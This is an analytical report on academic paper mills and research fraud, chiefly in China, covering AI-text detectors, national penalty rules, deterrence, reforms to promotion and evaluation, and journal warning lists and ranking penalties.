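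Publishers are still clearing the backlog. In 2026, the physics publisher IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 papers from three series of conference proceedings. One paper discussed "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" instead of smart grids and smart homes, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026). IOP had retracted 350 conference papers in an earlier case that Cabanac and others helped to expose. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts 350 papers at once* (2022) reported that IOP justified those retractions with evidence of manipulated publication and citations, not only the odd wording that had led investigators to the batch.

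A language model can reword a copied passage and leave "breast cancer" intact, so anyone who uses one instead of older paraphrasing software will leave no tortured phrases. Finding several in a paper is as suspicious as ever, but a recent paper may be fraudulent without containing any.

### Whether AI-text detectors can replace them

Detectors of AI-written text have improved much since OpenAI released one in January 2023. That tool caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and OpenAI withdrew it six months later. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that the best commercial detector made almost no errors in either direction, though an open-source one did badly. They tested passages such as news articles and reviews. Scientific papers are harder to classify because many scientists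 write the text themselves and then use a model to polish it.

Even a perfect AI detector would be a poor guide to fraud, because so many honest authors use AI. Suppose 5% of papers are fraudulent, and the detector correctly finds AI in 95% of those and in 77% of the honest ones (Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate for biomedical papers in 2025). A flagged paper then has about a 6% chance of being fraudulent, barely above the 5% for all papers.

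Suppose that an unexplained author joins the list after submission in 2% of honest papers and 30% of fraudulent ones. With these invented figures, finding such an author would raise the chance of fraud from 5% to 44%. Evidence about authorship, data or editors carries more weight because honest researchers rarely produce it by accident. Better prose doesn't remove this evidence either, since a mill still has to add its clients as authors and get an editor to accept the paper. An author who fabricates a paper alone with AI avoids both, so the data may be the only useful evidence.

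Invented references are also weak evidence that a paper came from a mill. Retraction Watch reported that at least nine of the 31 references in an editorial by an education journal's editors were wrong or nonexistent, but the editors are unlikely to have bought it from a mill.

### Authors who are wrongly accused

Judging papers by their style puts people who write in a second language at the greatest risk of false accusation. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. They treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, but writers with a limited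 vocabulary also produce it. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false-alarm rate fell to about 12%.

Newer detectors may have fixed this, but accuracy alone won't make them fair. If a journal investigated every paper with traces of AI, honest authors in China would be about three times as likely to face an inquiry as honest authors in Britain, going by Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates. They would be investigated mainly for using AI to help with their English. An inquiry could now lead to retraction, because COPE's guidelines treat undisclosed AI involvement as misrepresentation that can justify it. An editor who relies on that guidance should first check what the journal asked authors to declare when they submitted.

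Native speakers can be accused too. Elizabeth Wolkovich, an ecologist at the University of British Columbia, described in *Nature* in 2024 how a reviewer had decided that her manuscript was obviously the work of ChatGPT. She had written it herself and had a record of every change to the text. Few authors keep such a record, and it is unreasonable to expect a doctor to prove who wrote a sentence three years ago. Investigators can much more reasonably ask for the patient records or the laboratory notebook.

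Judging papers in batches creates a different risk, since an honest paper can appear in a corrupted special issue. Nancy Chescheir, who chairs COPE, acknowledged this to Retraction Watch, and COPE now recommends that editors offer uninvolved authors a fresh review before the retraction notice appears. But the damage can start earlier. Any honest author among the 1,000 at *Bioengineered* whose case was still open in October 2026 had spent 15 months with a public warning on their paper. A promotion committee that treated the warning as a finding of misconduct would have punished them before the investigation ended.

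## Punishing misconduct: national policies and their results

Once an employer has established what an author did, it must choose a penalty, and national rules often limit its options. Governments can also punish employers, editors and paper mills.

| Who is punished | Usual penalties | How this could reduce fraud | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Funding bans, loss of title, public naming | Buying a paper becomes riskier | Somebody has to detect the purchase |
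| Employers | Loss of research funds, bans on managers | They have a reason to investigate | They also have a reason to hide cases |
| Editors and publishers | Dismissal, deindexing | Fewer fraudulent papers get accepted | Many journals are based abroad |
| Mills | Fines, confiscated profits, prosecution | Prices rise, and seized records can expose clients | Sellers can move or reopen under another name |

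The type of penalty also matters. A hospital doctor who never applies for research grants loses nothing from a ten-year ban on them. Revoking a professional title takes away what the doctor bought the paper to get. Publicly naming offenders costs the government little and can affect them for the rest of their careers. Criminal law requires the strongest proof, but it also lets police search a paper mill's offices and identify its customers.

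### China's rules from 2020 to 2025

In September 2020, China's science ministry introduced misconduct rules and announced a database of offenders that other government bodies could check before awarding grants. The rules listed 64 offences, with penalties up to a permanent ban from related research, according to China Daily's *Ministry ramps up steps to prevent academic fraud* (2020). Dai Guoqing, the official in charge, said some institutions had prolonged investigations in the hope that the controversy would fade. Under the new rules, an institution that failed to investigate could have its budget cut.

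The *Rules for Investigating and Handling Research Dishonesty* (2022), which the ministry issued with 21 other bodies, set out the procedure for handling a case. The institution of the paper's first corresponding author leads the investigation. It checks the raw data and documents such as contracts and invoices, and either its academic committee or a panel of at least five experts assesses the scientific questions. The institution has six months, which it can normally extend to a year in very complicated cases.

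Bans last less than three years in fairly serious cases, three to five years in serious ones, and longer in the worst. An author who commits a minor offence may receive only a formal warning talk, unless they bought a paper or paid an agent to write or submit one. An author who withdraws a paper before anyone reports it may escape punishment if the paper has done little harm.

The 2022 rules also distinguish buying data from legitimately paying a laboratory for tests. A doctor whose hospital lacks the equipment may pay a laboratory to carry out the doctor's own experimental plan, but paying for data without really doing the research is misconduct.

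Chinese authorities audited retracted papers nationwide in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *Crackdown on Chinese research misconduct ‘not a game changer’* (2026). In November 2025 the science ministry began a campaign on papers by Chinese authors that international science journals had retracted. Li (2025) reported in *Ministry kicks off a campaign to crack down on misconduct* that the ministry promised to publicise the results, watch institutions with frequent retractions more closely, and punish those that covered up for their staff.

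Retractions give investigators a list of researchers to examine, but they are a poor starting point for finding new fraud because the inquiry has to wait for a journal to act. In its notice on the campaign, Fujian province also told institutions to check authors' contributions and data before publication, and to check the data behind their important papers every three to five years. Researchers who publish several papers in a short time can expect an extra check. If institutions do this, they could find fraud that no journal has noticed.

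### What the 2026 rules require about AI and employers

The 2022 rules don't mention AI, but using it to invent data would already have counted as fabrication. The science ministry's *Provisions on Investigating and Handling Violations in Science and Technology Activities*, in force since 20 March 2026, explicitly prohibit misusing "artificial intelligence or other means" to fabricate research materials or results.

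The penalty is a ban from publicly funded research and an entry in the misconduct database. The ban lasts up to three years if the project still met its main aims and can be permanent in the worst cases. The ministry allows milder treatment for trivial violations that did no obvious damage. It also allows lighter penalties for reasons such as admitting the violation and cooperating with the investigation, or giving back what was gained.

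By contrast, a ban for cheating in a grant application or project review is mandatory only if the cheating did serious harm or cost the state at least 300,000 yuan. Investigators don't need to prove either if they can show that the applicant fabricated material with AI. However, the words "or other means" may cover invented data of any kind, so the difference could be small.

The provisions don't define misuse. They don't require authors to disclose AI use either, so they leave help with English to the journals.

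An employer, such as a university, that conceals or tolerates its researchers' violations also faces a ban from publicly funded research, even if no financial loss can be shown. One that only investigates slowly or badly must be banned only if this causes serious harm or a loss of at least 300,000 yuan. A university that wants to protect a star professor therefore runs less risk by delaying the inquiry than by hiding evidence. If the employer organised the violations or managed its research very badly, the managers directly responsible face a ban of the same length as the employer's.

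The health commission also issued a plan in February 2026 that set a three-year target for turning around what it called an unhealthy culture of research integrity in medicine (quoted in Yi Zhi, 2026, *National Natural Science Foundation Reports 31 Projects*).

### Cases that China publicised in 2026

The health commission named the authors in 28 cases on 10 July. CCTV News's *National Health Commission Reports 28 Cases of Fraud in Medical Papers* (2026) reproduces the notice, which includes two lifetime bans from publicly funded research. Both banned doctors worked at Jiangxi Provincial People's Hospital and had invented parts of the research process, altered records and listed authors who had contributed nothing of substance. One was an author of five of the papers. The other had coauthored two more papers in the notice, but investigators found no misconduct by that doctor in either. The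 investigators evidently looked at what each person had done, which a journal that retracts a batch of papers usually can't do.

On 28 August, the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, announced another 31 cases of misconduct. The foundation's 2022 measures let it punish misconduct at any stage from the grant application to the published paper. China Youth Daily's *National Natural Science Foundation Reports 31 Cases of Research Misconduct* (2026) reports that bans on applying for the foundation's grants ranged from three to seven years and that the foundation reclaimed money in 16 cases. Ten cases involved bought data or papers, ghostwritten grant applications, or papers submitted by an agent.

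Most of the attention went to the cases of four prominent academics whom a blogger known as Student Geng, a PhD dropout, publicly accused of misconduct in April. All four lost their posts, and three had been deans or associate deans, according to PTI's *China sacks 4 top professors, launches sweeping crackdown against academic misconduct* (2026). The foundation also ordered the repayment of more than 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million). Caixin found no earlier case in which the foundation had revoked a grant from its fund for distinguished young scholars.

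The findings in these four cases differed considerably. In one, researchers had estimated some data and reused or wrongly pasted other data, and the foundation barred them for seven and five years. In another, two researchers who had adjusted some of their data were barred for three years and lost four grants. Two of Geng's targets were at Tongji and Nankai, the universities whose papers *Nature* journals had retracted in July.

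For most of the cases, the dates don't support PTI's claim that Geng triggered the foundation's largest-ever investigation. Ten of the bans began on 23 December 2025, months before the accusations, and Yi Zhi links only four cases to the videos. Geng may well have made the foundation act faster in those four. The foundation waited eight months to publicise the ten earlier penalties, so they could have deterred few people in the meantime.

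The health commission announced 12 more cases on 5 November, all involving paper mills, as Xinhua reported. The penalties for the main authors were generally harsher than the foundation's, and many of them affected promotion as well as funding. These four examples come from ScienceNet's copy of the notice:

| What a main author did | Published | Funding ban | Effect on promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
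| Bought a paper on breast cancer | 2017 | 10 years | Barred for 6 years |
| Had a mill submit a paper on elbow arthritis | 2022 | 10 years | Lost a title gained through misconduct, barred for 1 year |
| Bought another paper on breast cancer | 2024 | 10 years | Barred for 10 years |
| Bought data for a paper on organ failure | Never | 5 years | Barred for 5 years |

Similar conduct can therefore lead to very different penalties. The foundation barred several people for only three years for buying data, while hospitals in the November notice imposed ten-year bans for it. This is partly because the foundation controls only its own grants and can't decide whether a hospital promotes someone.

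Ten of the 12 papers in the November notice had been published, between 2.2 and 9.1 years before the notice, with a median of 4.2 years. For the first 13 cases in the July notice, the median was 3.8 years. The hospitals may have imposed the penalties some time before the commission publicised them, so the delay before punishment could be shorter.

None of the 31 cases in August or the 12 in November mentions AI. Six of the ten published papers in the November cases came out before ChatGPT was released. If similar delays continue, many authors who commit misconduct with AI today won't appear in a public notice until about 2030. The AI clause in the 2026 provisions remains largely untested.

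### Who is missing from the notices

The health commission named the doctors in the November cases but no paper mills. Chinese law already prohibits the trade. The 2026 provisions list selling, ghostwriting and submitting papers for others among the unlawful acts that authorities must deal with, and the 2022 rules require an employer that discovers a mill to report it. The Taizhou arrests in 2020 showed that police can shut down a seller with more than 1,000 customers.

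Action against mills may also help to catch their clients. Two papers in the November notice and at least two in the commission's notice of 30 July had never been published, so no reader could have spotted them. The commission said only that other government departments had passed on the leads, but a mill's records are an obvious place to find an unpublished manuscript and its buyer's name. If the leads came from such records, one raid could expose more buyers than years of checking images.

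The foundation also rarely holds institutions responsible. *Analysis of cases of research misconduct investigated and dealt with NSFC* examined 67 cases that the foundation publicised from 2019 to 2021 and found that institutions were mainly responsible in fewer than 4%. In August 2026 the foundation penalised an institution in one case out of 31, or about 3%. That case concerned a hospital's poor supervision of project finances, and the foundation decided it under the old 2020 rules. So far, none of these notices reports that a university was punished under the new provisions because it protected a dishonest researcher.

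Hospital doctors have appeared in official misconduct notices for years. *Research on the characteristics and the handling countermeasures of dishonesty in medical scientific research* covers 672 cases that three national bodies publicised between 2015 and May 2022. Hospitals accounted for 536 of them, and 48% of the cases involved bought or ghostwritten papers.

### How other countries investigate and punish

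The United States also leaves investigations to employers, but the federal Office of Research Integrity reviews the findings in publicly funded health research and can seek to exclude a researcher from federal funding. Prosecutions are rare and usually concern the grant money. In 2015 a court sentenced Dong-Pyou Han, a former Iowa State University scientist, to nearly five years in prison for false statements connected with faked HIV vaccine results. Someone who bought a paper to get a job and received no federal money would be much harder to prosecute this way.

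No US federal offence specifically targets the sale of research papers. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission won a $50.1 million court order under consumer law against OMICS, an Indian publisher that had deceived authors about its journals' peer review and fees. But consumer law protects customers from deception, and a paper mill that delivers what its client ordered deceives the client's employer and the paper's readers instead. This approach is therefore better suited to fake journals than to competent mills.

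India's University Grants Commission issued national rules on plagiarism in 2018, which universities enforce through their own panels. The penalty depends on how much of the text matches other work. There is no penalty for an overlap of up to 10%. A lecturer whose overlap is more than 60% must withdraw the manuscript, loses two annual pay rises and can't take on new research students for three years. Penalties based on overlap don't fit the current trade in papers, because a purchased study with newly written text could have almost no overlap with earlier work, and a chatbot can reword a copied one. India has no specific offence of selling a research paper, although general fraud law might apply.

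Since 2020, Swedish universities have had to refer suspected fabrication, falsification and plagiarism to a national board, which decides whether misconduct occurred. The employer then chooses the penalty. This removes a conflict of interest, because a university can no longer clear its own professor. But the university can still choose a lenient penalty, and it must notice the problem or receive a complaint before it can refer a case.

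In 2022, England made it a crime to sell assignments to students, but that law doesn't generally cover a journal article written for a doctor. Among these countries, China has the most explicit prohibition on selling research papers. It also has a very large market for them, so a prohibition alone isn't enough to stop the trade.

### Whether the penalties deter

In the earlier example, a buyer who stood to lose $50,000 profited as long as the chance of punishment was below 7.4%. Delaying the punishment raises that threshold, because people care less about a loss that is years away. With a delay of 4.2 years and an annual discount rate of 5%, the $50,000 loss is worth about $40,700 today, and the break-even chance rises to 9.1%. For a more impatient buyer with a discount rate of 20%, it rises to 16%.

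These chances cover the whole period, and a buyer can be caught in any year. If employers punished 1% of the remaining buyers every year for ten years, they would punish just under 10% of all buyers, and the purchase in the example would roughly break even at the 5% discount rate. A 1% annual rate seems achievable for a hospital that regularly checks the data behind its papers, but less plausible for one that waits for journals to act.

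We can't work out the real chance of punishment from the notices, because hospitals also punish people without any national notice, as the one in Jining did, and many authors of retracted papers did nothing wrong. Public punishment does look very unlikely. The three main notices in 2026 contain 71 cases, while Oppenlaender counted 29,867 retracted papers with authors in China since 1997.

A bigger problem with delay is that the buyer keeps the benefits of promotion in the meantime. Under the invented promotion rule from earlier, which adds $5,500 a year to pay, a doctor who loses the title after four years has already gained about $19,500. If we halve this as before to allow for Chinese prices, the gain is $9,750, while two first-author slots cost $1,576 at the median asking price. A doctor who was sure of promotion could therefore profit even if demotion were certain after four years, unless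 the hospital also reclaimed the extra pay or imposed some other penalty.

Hospitals don't usually go even that far. Of the ten published papers in November, only one led to an author losing a title. Hospitals barred most of the other main authors from seeking further promotion, which means nothing to a doctor who already holds the highest rank and little to one close to retirement.

In many of the July cases, the authors' institutions combined a repeat offender's violations and applied only the heaviest penalty. Investigators are supposed to treat repeated misconduct more severely, so a second bought paper may lengthen a ban. But a doctor who already expects a lifetime ban if caught has little more to lose by buying a third or fourth. Reclaiming the reward for each paper separately would at least make every purchase a financial risk.

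There is some indirect evidence that enforcement works. The Dutch survey linked less misconduct to the expectation of detection, and Fanelli and colleagues linked it to national misconduct laws. We can't tell from either correlation whether a ten-year ban deters more people than a three-year one. The example suggests that raising the chance of detection and taking back the rewards a paper brought are more promising than adding years to a funding ban.

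A direct test of deterrence would need a measure of misconduct that doesn't depend on how hard the authorities look for it. Fujian's data checks could provide one if institutions chose papers at random and published how many failed. If the share of failures fell more in hospitals that had recently punished someone than in similar hospitals that hadn't, deterrence would be a good explanation.

### Publication pressure and weak enforcement

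Critics of the 2026 provisions argue that tougher penalties don't address the reason people cheat. Alicia Hennig, a researcher at the Institute for Security and Development Policy in Sweden, told Times Higher Education that China had regulated academic misconduct dozens of times since 2006 without addressing its causes. She blames publication pressure, the wrong incentives, and universities' reluctance to damage their reputations by punishing staff. A professor at a Chinese university, who asked not to be named, expected little to change and said universities already had "zero tolerance" policies.

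The November cases give this argument some support. Nine of the ten published papers appeared after the misconduct database was set up in 2020, and five of them after the 2022 rules. The threat of an entry in the database didn't stop those buyers. But the notices list only people who went ahead, so we can't tell how many others decided not to.

Hennig's point about reluctant universities is an argument for better enforcement, but China's experience suggests that changing the rules on incentives isn't enough either. In 2020 the ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for papers. Yet the July notice orders a doctor to return the research reward and publication subsidy for a paper from July 2024, and the November notice reclaims prize money and publication fees for one from February 2024. Some of this may have been general prize money, and an order to return a reward may be standard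 wording. But if hospitals were still paying people to publish, they were ignoring the 2020 reform four years later, and neither notice indicates that anyone punished them for it.

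## Changing promotion rules, rankings and journal lists

A penalty deters people only if they expect to be caught. An employer can also change how it evaluates researchers so that a bought paper is worth less to its buyer. Many institutions have tried this, but few measured misconduct before and after, so most of the evidence is about what people published or how committees behaved.

### Dropping the quota

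Students who want only a degree have no reason to buy a paper if the degree no longer requires one. By April 2021, Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had stopped requiring PhD students to publish before graduating, according to Times Higher Education's *Leading Chinese universities axe publication requirement for PhDs* (2021). Some legislators wanted every Chinese university to do the same.

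From 2016, doctoral students in India had to publish at least one paper in a refereed journal before submitting a thesis. The University Grants Commission dropped this national requirement in November 2022. Its chairman at the time, M. Jagadesh Kumar, said about three-quarters of the papers written under the rule had not appeared in good journals indexed by Scopus. This suggests that the quota produced a lot of weak work, but not that the work was fraudulent.

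Indian universities can still set their own publication requirements. Under the commission's 2018 rules, applicants for assistant professorships also get marks for each paper when universities draw up a shortlist, so a student who wants an academic job still gains from publishing. For other students, the main drawback of the change is that no outside reviewer sees the work before the examiners do. A student can also have a chatbot write the thesis itself, which makes a thorough oral examination more important.

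### What China changed in 2018 and 2020

China tried to change the rules for almost all its researchers. In 2018 five national bodies told universities and institutes to stop misusing papers, titles, degrees and awards as indicators, but little changed, according to *China's Research Evaluation Reform* (Shu, Liu and Larivière, 2022). After the coronavirus pandemic began, Chinese scientists reported human-to-human transmission in an American journal, and local health workers learned of it from the paper. The public was furious, and in February 2020 the science and education ministries issued two documents on research evaluation.

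The Chinese policies banned cash rewards for individual papers. They also barred universities from setting numerical publication targets, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science. The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Chinese Policy Could Reshape Global STM Publishing* (2020) explained that papers would remain a main indicator only in basic research, where assessors would consider a few "representative works". At least a third of a researcher's papers were supposed to appear in Chinese journals.

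The ministries left the details to the provinces. Shu and colleagues found that 16 of the 31 provincial science departments wrote their own documents and the other 15 forwarded the ministries' documents. None of the 16 proposed an alternative to counting papers in the Science Citation Index. The education ministry also kept using citation indicators to select universities for Double First-Class, a programme that brings substantial extra funding. This makes it hard for university presidents to tell staff that indexed papers no longer matter.

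Chinese researchers published 590,649 papers in Web of Science journals in 2020, a record at the time. Most of that research began before the reform, so the total doesn't show that the reform failed. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* suggests that pressure from Double First-Class could explain why misconduct continued after the ban on bonuses. The evidence for this is weak because it comes partly from the survey of medical residents whose answers looked suspiciously uniform.

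### Ending payment per paper

Abolishing bonuses removes the reward for publishing beyond what a promotion requires, and may do little to reduce the amount of good research. In *Changing Incentives to Publish*, Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011) found that countries with cash bonuses sent many more papers to *Science* but did not get more accepted. Nature Index reported that some researchers who welcomed China's ban on bonuses still thought it might make the country less competitive.

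Universities got around the ban almost immediately. According to Shu and colleagues, some replaced the cash with points for each indexed paper and converted the points into salary at the end of the year. An auditor should look at how a university calculates annual pay, because the payments may not be called bonuses.

AI makes small rewards more tempting, because a bonus too small to buy an authorship slot may still exceed the cost of generating a paper with a chatbot.

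### Judging a few chosen works

A committee that considers only a candidate's best few pieces gives no credit for a long list of weak ones and has time to read what it receives. But each piece then matters more, so a dishonest candidate can put all their resources into one convincing fake paper. The flagged cancer papers suggest that publication in a top journal does not rule out misconduct.

In China, Chongqing's human resources and health authorities (2022) told assessors not to use the number of papers or Science Citation Index measures as a precondition or a direct basis for promotion. Applicants for senior medical titles submit up to five works. At the largest hospitals, these must include at least one each for clinical skill, teaching and research.

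A paper is one of nine ways to meet the research condition for an associate chief physician. The others include:

- a patent;
- a completed research project;
- 20,000 characters of a textbook or monograph;
- 200,000 yuan of income from technology transfer.

A doctor can therefore be promoted without a paper, but some of the alternatives are also easy to buy or fake. The Indian firm in the BuyTheBy collection already sells places on textbooks and patents, and a chatbot can draft 20,000 characters in minutes. The paper option requires a "high-quality" journal, so the journal's reputation still counts. Similarly, national guidance on university titles says paper counts are only for reference, but tells each university to draw up a list of high-level journals.

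### Separating clinical from research careers

Doctors who can be promoted for treating patients have less need to fake research. In September 2020, China's State Council decided that clinical practice should count most in doctors' promotions, according to the National Health Commission's *Premier Li stresses clinic practice in professional appraisal* (2020).

Chongqing's rules relax the research requirement most at smaller hospitals, where applicants can combine clinical work with teaching and do no research. Primary care staff don't need papers either. Assessors examine five case records drawn at random and three that the applicant chooses. This review is harder to game with AI than a publication list, because the applicant can't choose five of the cases and the hospital should have its own records of those patients. Henan's 2022 rules stopped requiring papers and set minimum clinical workloads,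 according to the Zhengzhou Human Resources and Social Security Bureau.

Campbell's law applies to workload requirements as much as to paper counts. A surgeon who is 20 operations short of the requirement has a reason to operate on patients who could have waited. Chongqing also considers complications, length of stay and cost, which should discourage some unnecessary surgery but could make surgeons less willing to accept the sickest patients.

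It is unclear how far hospitals follow the new rules. *The Association of Attending Physicians' Publications and Patients' Readmission Rates*, published in 2022, still says that teaching hospitals require indexed papers from recruits and tie promotions and bonuses to new ones, though some of this may describe practice before the reform. None of these sources compares fraud among doctors before and after the change.

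### DORA, CoARA and narrative CVs

Two international agreements ask institutions to rely less on metrics. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which a group of editors and publishers drafted in 2012, says institutions should not use journal impact factors to judge individual papers or researchers, or to decide hiring, promotion and funding. More than 20,000 people and organisations have signed it.

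The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) grew out of a European agreement in 2022. Its members promise to base assessment mainly on expert judgement, recognise many kinds of contribution, abandon inappropriate uses of the impact factor and h-index, and avoid using university rankings to assess researchers. They also agree to publish an action plan and report their progress. The agreement has no enforcement body that can overturn a promotion.

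Some signatories have changed their rules. Utrecht University announced in 2021 that it would stop using the impact factor in hiring and promotion, and more than 170 Dutch academics objected that this would make decisions more arbitrary. Spain's national evaluation agency signed both agreements and then revised the assessment that gives academics a pay supplement for six years of research. Applicants still submit five pieces of work, but they now explain what each one contributed, and the journal's rank counts for less.

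These examples show that written criteria can change, but not whether committees stopped looking up impact factors or whether misconduct fell. *Beyond the Binary* (2025) argues that the deeper theoretical problems of research evaluation remain unresolved despite DORA and similar declarations.

Many signatories have also adopted narrative CVs, in which people describe their contributions instead of listing publications. The Royal Society introduced one in 2019, and Britain's main public research funder later adopted a version. Funders have mostly evaluated the format by asking applicants and reviewers for their opinions, which can't show whether it selects better or more honest researchers. Narrative CVs also take longer to write and read.

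The narrative CV is probably the easiest of these changes to game with AI, because a language model can make a thin record sound impressive. Funders can limit this by asking for evidence of each claim and interviewing the finalists.

### Auditing raw data

If an employer checks the data behind randomly chosen papers, researchers who commit misconduct risk being caught even when no reader notices anything odd. Random choice also protects the employer from accusations of singling people out. Fujian's instruction to check important papers every few years is a step in this direction, but the province has not reported how many papers fail.

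Journals have better evidence of what raw data can reveal. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials* (2021), John Carlisle, an editor at *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 clinical trials submitted to the journal from 2017 to 2020. He judged that 44% of the 153 trials with data on individual patients contained false data, compared with 2% of the 373 without. The editors often requested the data because they were already suspicious, so 44% isn't the rate of fraud in trials generally. But the size of the difference suggests that reviewers who see only summary tables miss a lot of false data.

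Some authors can't or won't provide data. Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, editor of *Molecular Brain*, asked for the raw data behind 41 manuscripts. Authors withdrew 21, and he rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data were insufficient. Poor record-keeping may explain many of these cases, so a failed audit should lead to an investigation before any punishment.

AI can also invent raw data. In 2023, researchers had a language model create a dataset that falsely favoured one eye operation over another. Specialists who examined it found signs of fabrication, but newer models may leave fewer. Auditors should therefore compare a study's data with records that the author doesn't control.

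### Rewarding replication and shared data

Researchers often get little credit for repeating a study or publishing their data, although both help others find errors. In 2014, the journal *Psychological Science* began awarding badges to papers with open data. The share of its papers that reported open data rose from under 3% to 39% by the first half of 2015, while comparable journals changed little. A later randomised trial at *BMJ Open* found no clear benefit from badges, so the rise at *Psychological Science* may have depended on other changes there or on enthusiasm within the field.

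Replication can be very slow. One project planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 cancer papers but completed only 50 from 23 papers in about eight years.

Paying a fixed amount for each replication would also attract people who write formulaic papers. They could rerun a published NHANES analysis on different years, using AI for most of the work, and call it a replication. Rewarding each shared dataset would encourage people to upload invented ones. Funders can reduce both risks by choosing in advance which studies are worth repeating and by giving credit for datasets that independent researchers have successfully used.

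### The case for keeping metrics

All of these alternatives give evaluators more power. Shu and colleagues note that many Chinese scholars considered paper counts fairer than peer review, which they thought favoured seniority and *guanxi*, or personal connections. When papers are counted, a researcher who has published good work but lacks connections can at least cite the number.

Spain provides stronger evidence that this concern is reasonable. For several years, it chose the members of its national promotion committees by lottery. *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2015) found that candidates did considerably better when the draw included their supervisor, a coauthor or a colleague. Because the draw was random, it is unlikely that these candidates were simply better than the others.

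Metrics are also cheap, and even a poor university can look up a citation count for almost nothing. By contrast, the 2021 round of Britain's Research Excellence Framework, which relies on expert panels, cost an estimated £471 million. That is about £2,500 for each of the roughly 186,000 outputs that universities submitted, although the total also covers other parts of the exercise.

These are good reasons to use metrics as a check on a committee. A committee that wants to promote someone with a much weaker record than a rival's could have to explain why in writing. But if AI lets people produce papers with very little effort, the number of papers will be weaker evidence of who did the work, and being easy to count will be less of an advantage.

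### Deducting points for retractions

India's National Institutional Ranking Framework (NIRF) started deducting points for retractions in 2025. The agency said it would count papers retracted in the previous three calendar years and their citations, according to Science Chronicle's *NIRF to award mild penalty this year to institutions for retractions* (2025). It planned harsher penalties later and might exclude persistent offenders for several years. An official said in The Free Press Journal's *NIRF To Introduce Negative Marking For Retracted Research Papers* that "unless we give negative marks, people will not correct it".

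The deduction applied to the overall, engineering, university and research institution rankings, according to Careers360's *NIRF 2026 Rankings Soon*. Indian press reports from September 2025, listed in American University of Beirut's *In the Media*, said that the penalties barely changed the rankings and that some penalised universities still rose.

In Careers360's *NIRF revamps ranking system*, Anindya Sen, a former management professor, objected that papers retracted two or three years after publication would escape the penalty. They would if the agency counts only recently published papers. If it goes by the date of retraction instead, universities lose points now for papers that earlier managers encouraged.

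A larger deduction could also discourage honest correction. Suppose a university discovers a fraudulent paper that nobody else has noticed. If it tells the journal, it loses one point. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that an outsider will expose the paper, so the expected loss is only 0.1 points. To make reporting the better choice, the agency would have to deduct more than ten points for a concealed paper, and it would have to prove that the university knew about the fraud.

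The same problem affects comparisons between universities. Two universities might each have 20 fraudulent papers. If one finds and reports all 20, while the other doesn't look and outsiders find two, the first loses ten times as many points.

The agency could exempt retractions that the authors or their employer requested. Under China's 2022 rules, individuals may similarly escape punishment if they withdraw a paper early. But a university might report a paper only after hearing that a journalist was about to expose it, and retraction notices often don't mention who raised the problem. The agency could ask universities for dated evidence of their own inquiries before granting the exemption.

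### Indices of integrity risk

Lokman Meho of the American University of Beirut created the Research Integrity Risk Index (RI²) to identify universities whose publishing looks suspicious. *Gaming the Metrics?*, which introduced the index, describes universities whose output had grown by as much as 965% while their researchers became less likely to be first or corresponding authors. The index now combines the share of a university's papers in journals removed from Scopus or Web of Science, its retraction rate and its self-citation rate, according to the American University of Beirut's *RI²*.

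The original version had only the first two components. It rescaled each one with the formula

(university's rate − lowest rate) / (highest rate − lowest rate)

and averaged the results. Suppose retraction rates range from 0 to 10 per 1,000 papers. A university with a rate of 2 scores 0.2. If the worst university's rate then rises to 40, the same university's score drops to 0.05 although it has changed nothing.

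That version also gave a "red flag" to universities in the worst 5%. Because the percentage was fixed, the same share of universities would get red flags whether fraud almost disappeared or doubled everywhere.

In *Rethinking the RI² Index*, Akkawi questioned whether two indicators were enough to measure integrity. Retractions can indicate either fraud or a serious effort to remove it. The measure based on deindexed journals also penalizes authors who published before anyone suspected a problem, and it treats journals removed for minor editorial failings the same as those run by fraudsters.

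Meho's team says the index is "diagnostic, not punitive". That is a sensible use, but the team can't stop a ministry from cutting a red-flagged university's budget. *From Risk to Resilience* (Meho, 2025) advises universities on improving their standing and announces a further measure that counts first and corresponding authors on retracted papers. This should be fairer to universities whose staff were only minor coauthors. A rival index from SCImago uses nine indicators, which makes it harder to manipulate any single one but also harder to work out why a university scored badly.

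### Leaving the rankings

A university can also stop taking part in rankings. Three Chinese universities, including Nanjing, reportedly withdrew from international rankings in 2022. Utrecht declined to submit data to the Times Higher Education ranking in 2023, and Zurich withdrew from it in 2024.

Withdrawing from a ranking works only if the ranking needs data from the university. The Shanghai ranking uses public sources, so a university can't leave it. Withdrawal also does little for staff if the university keeps the same publication targets. Utrecht and Zurich were already well known, but a less famous university that withdraws may lose foreign students.

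### Warning lists and deindexing

Since 2020, a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has published a list of international journals that authors should be wary of. Caixin Global's *The Chinese Scholars Taking On Fraud in Academic Journals* (2023) reports that the first edition named 65 journals and that one warning can cost a journal 70 million yuan ($10.1 million) a year. Publishers therefore have a strong reason to keep paper mills out.

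According to BNBU, the team considered signs of paper mills along with fees, rejection rates, self-citation and rapid growth. Some of these have innocent explanations, since a good new journal can grow quickly. The 2025 edition also covered journals that used publishing funds inefficiently, Library Learning Space reports, so a listing doesn't necessarily mean anyone suspects fraud. The compilers asked readers not to combine that edition with earlier ones. A promotion committee should use the list that was in force when the author submitted the paper.

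Authors can't check every list. *Report on China's OA Journal and Early Warning Lists* (Yan, Robertson and Na, 2025) describes a confidential list kept by a government information institute. If an employer relies on that list, a doctor could lose credit for a paper without having had any way to know that the journal was listed.

India has scrapped its national list of approved journals. The University Grants Commission suggested criteria for choosing journals instead, Careers360 reported. Universities can now respond faster to a compromised journal, but a weak university can also approve whatever journals its staff already use.

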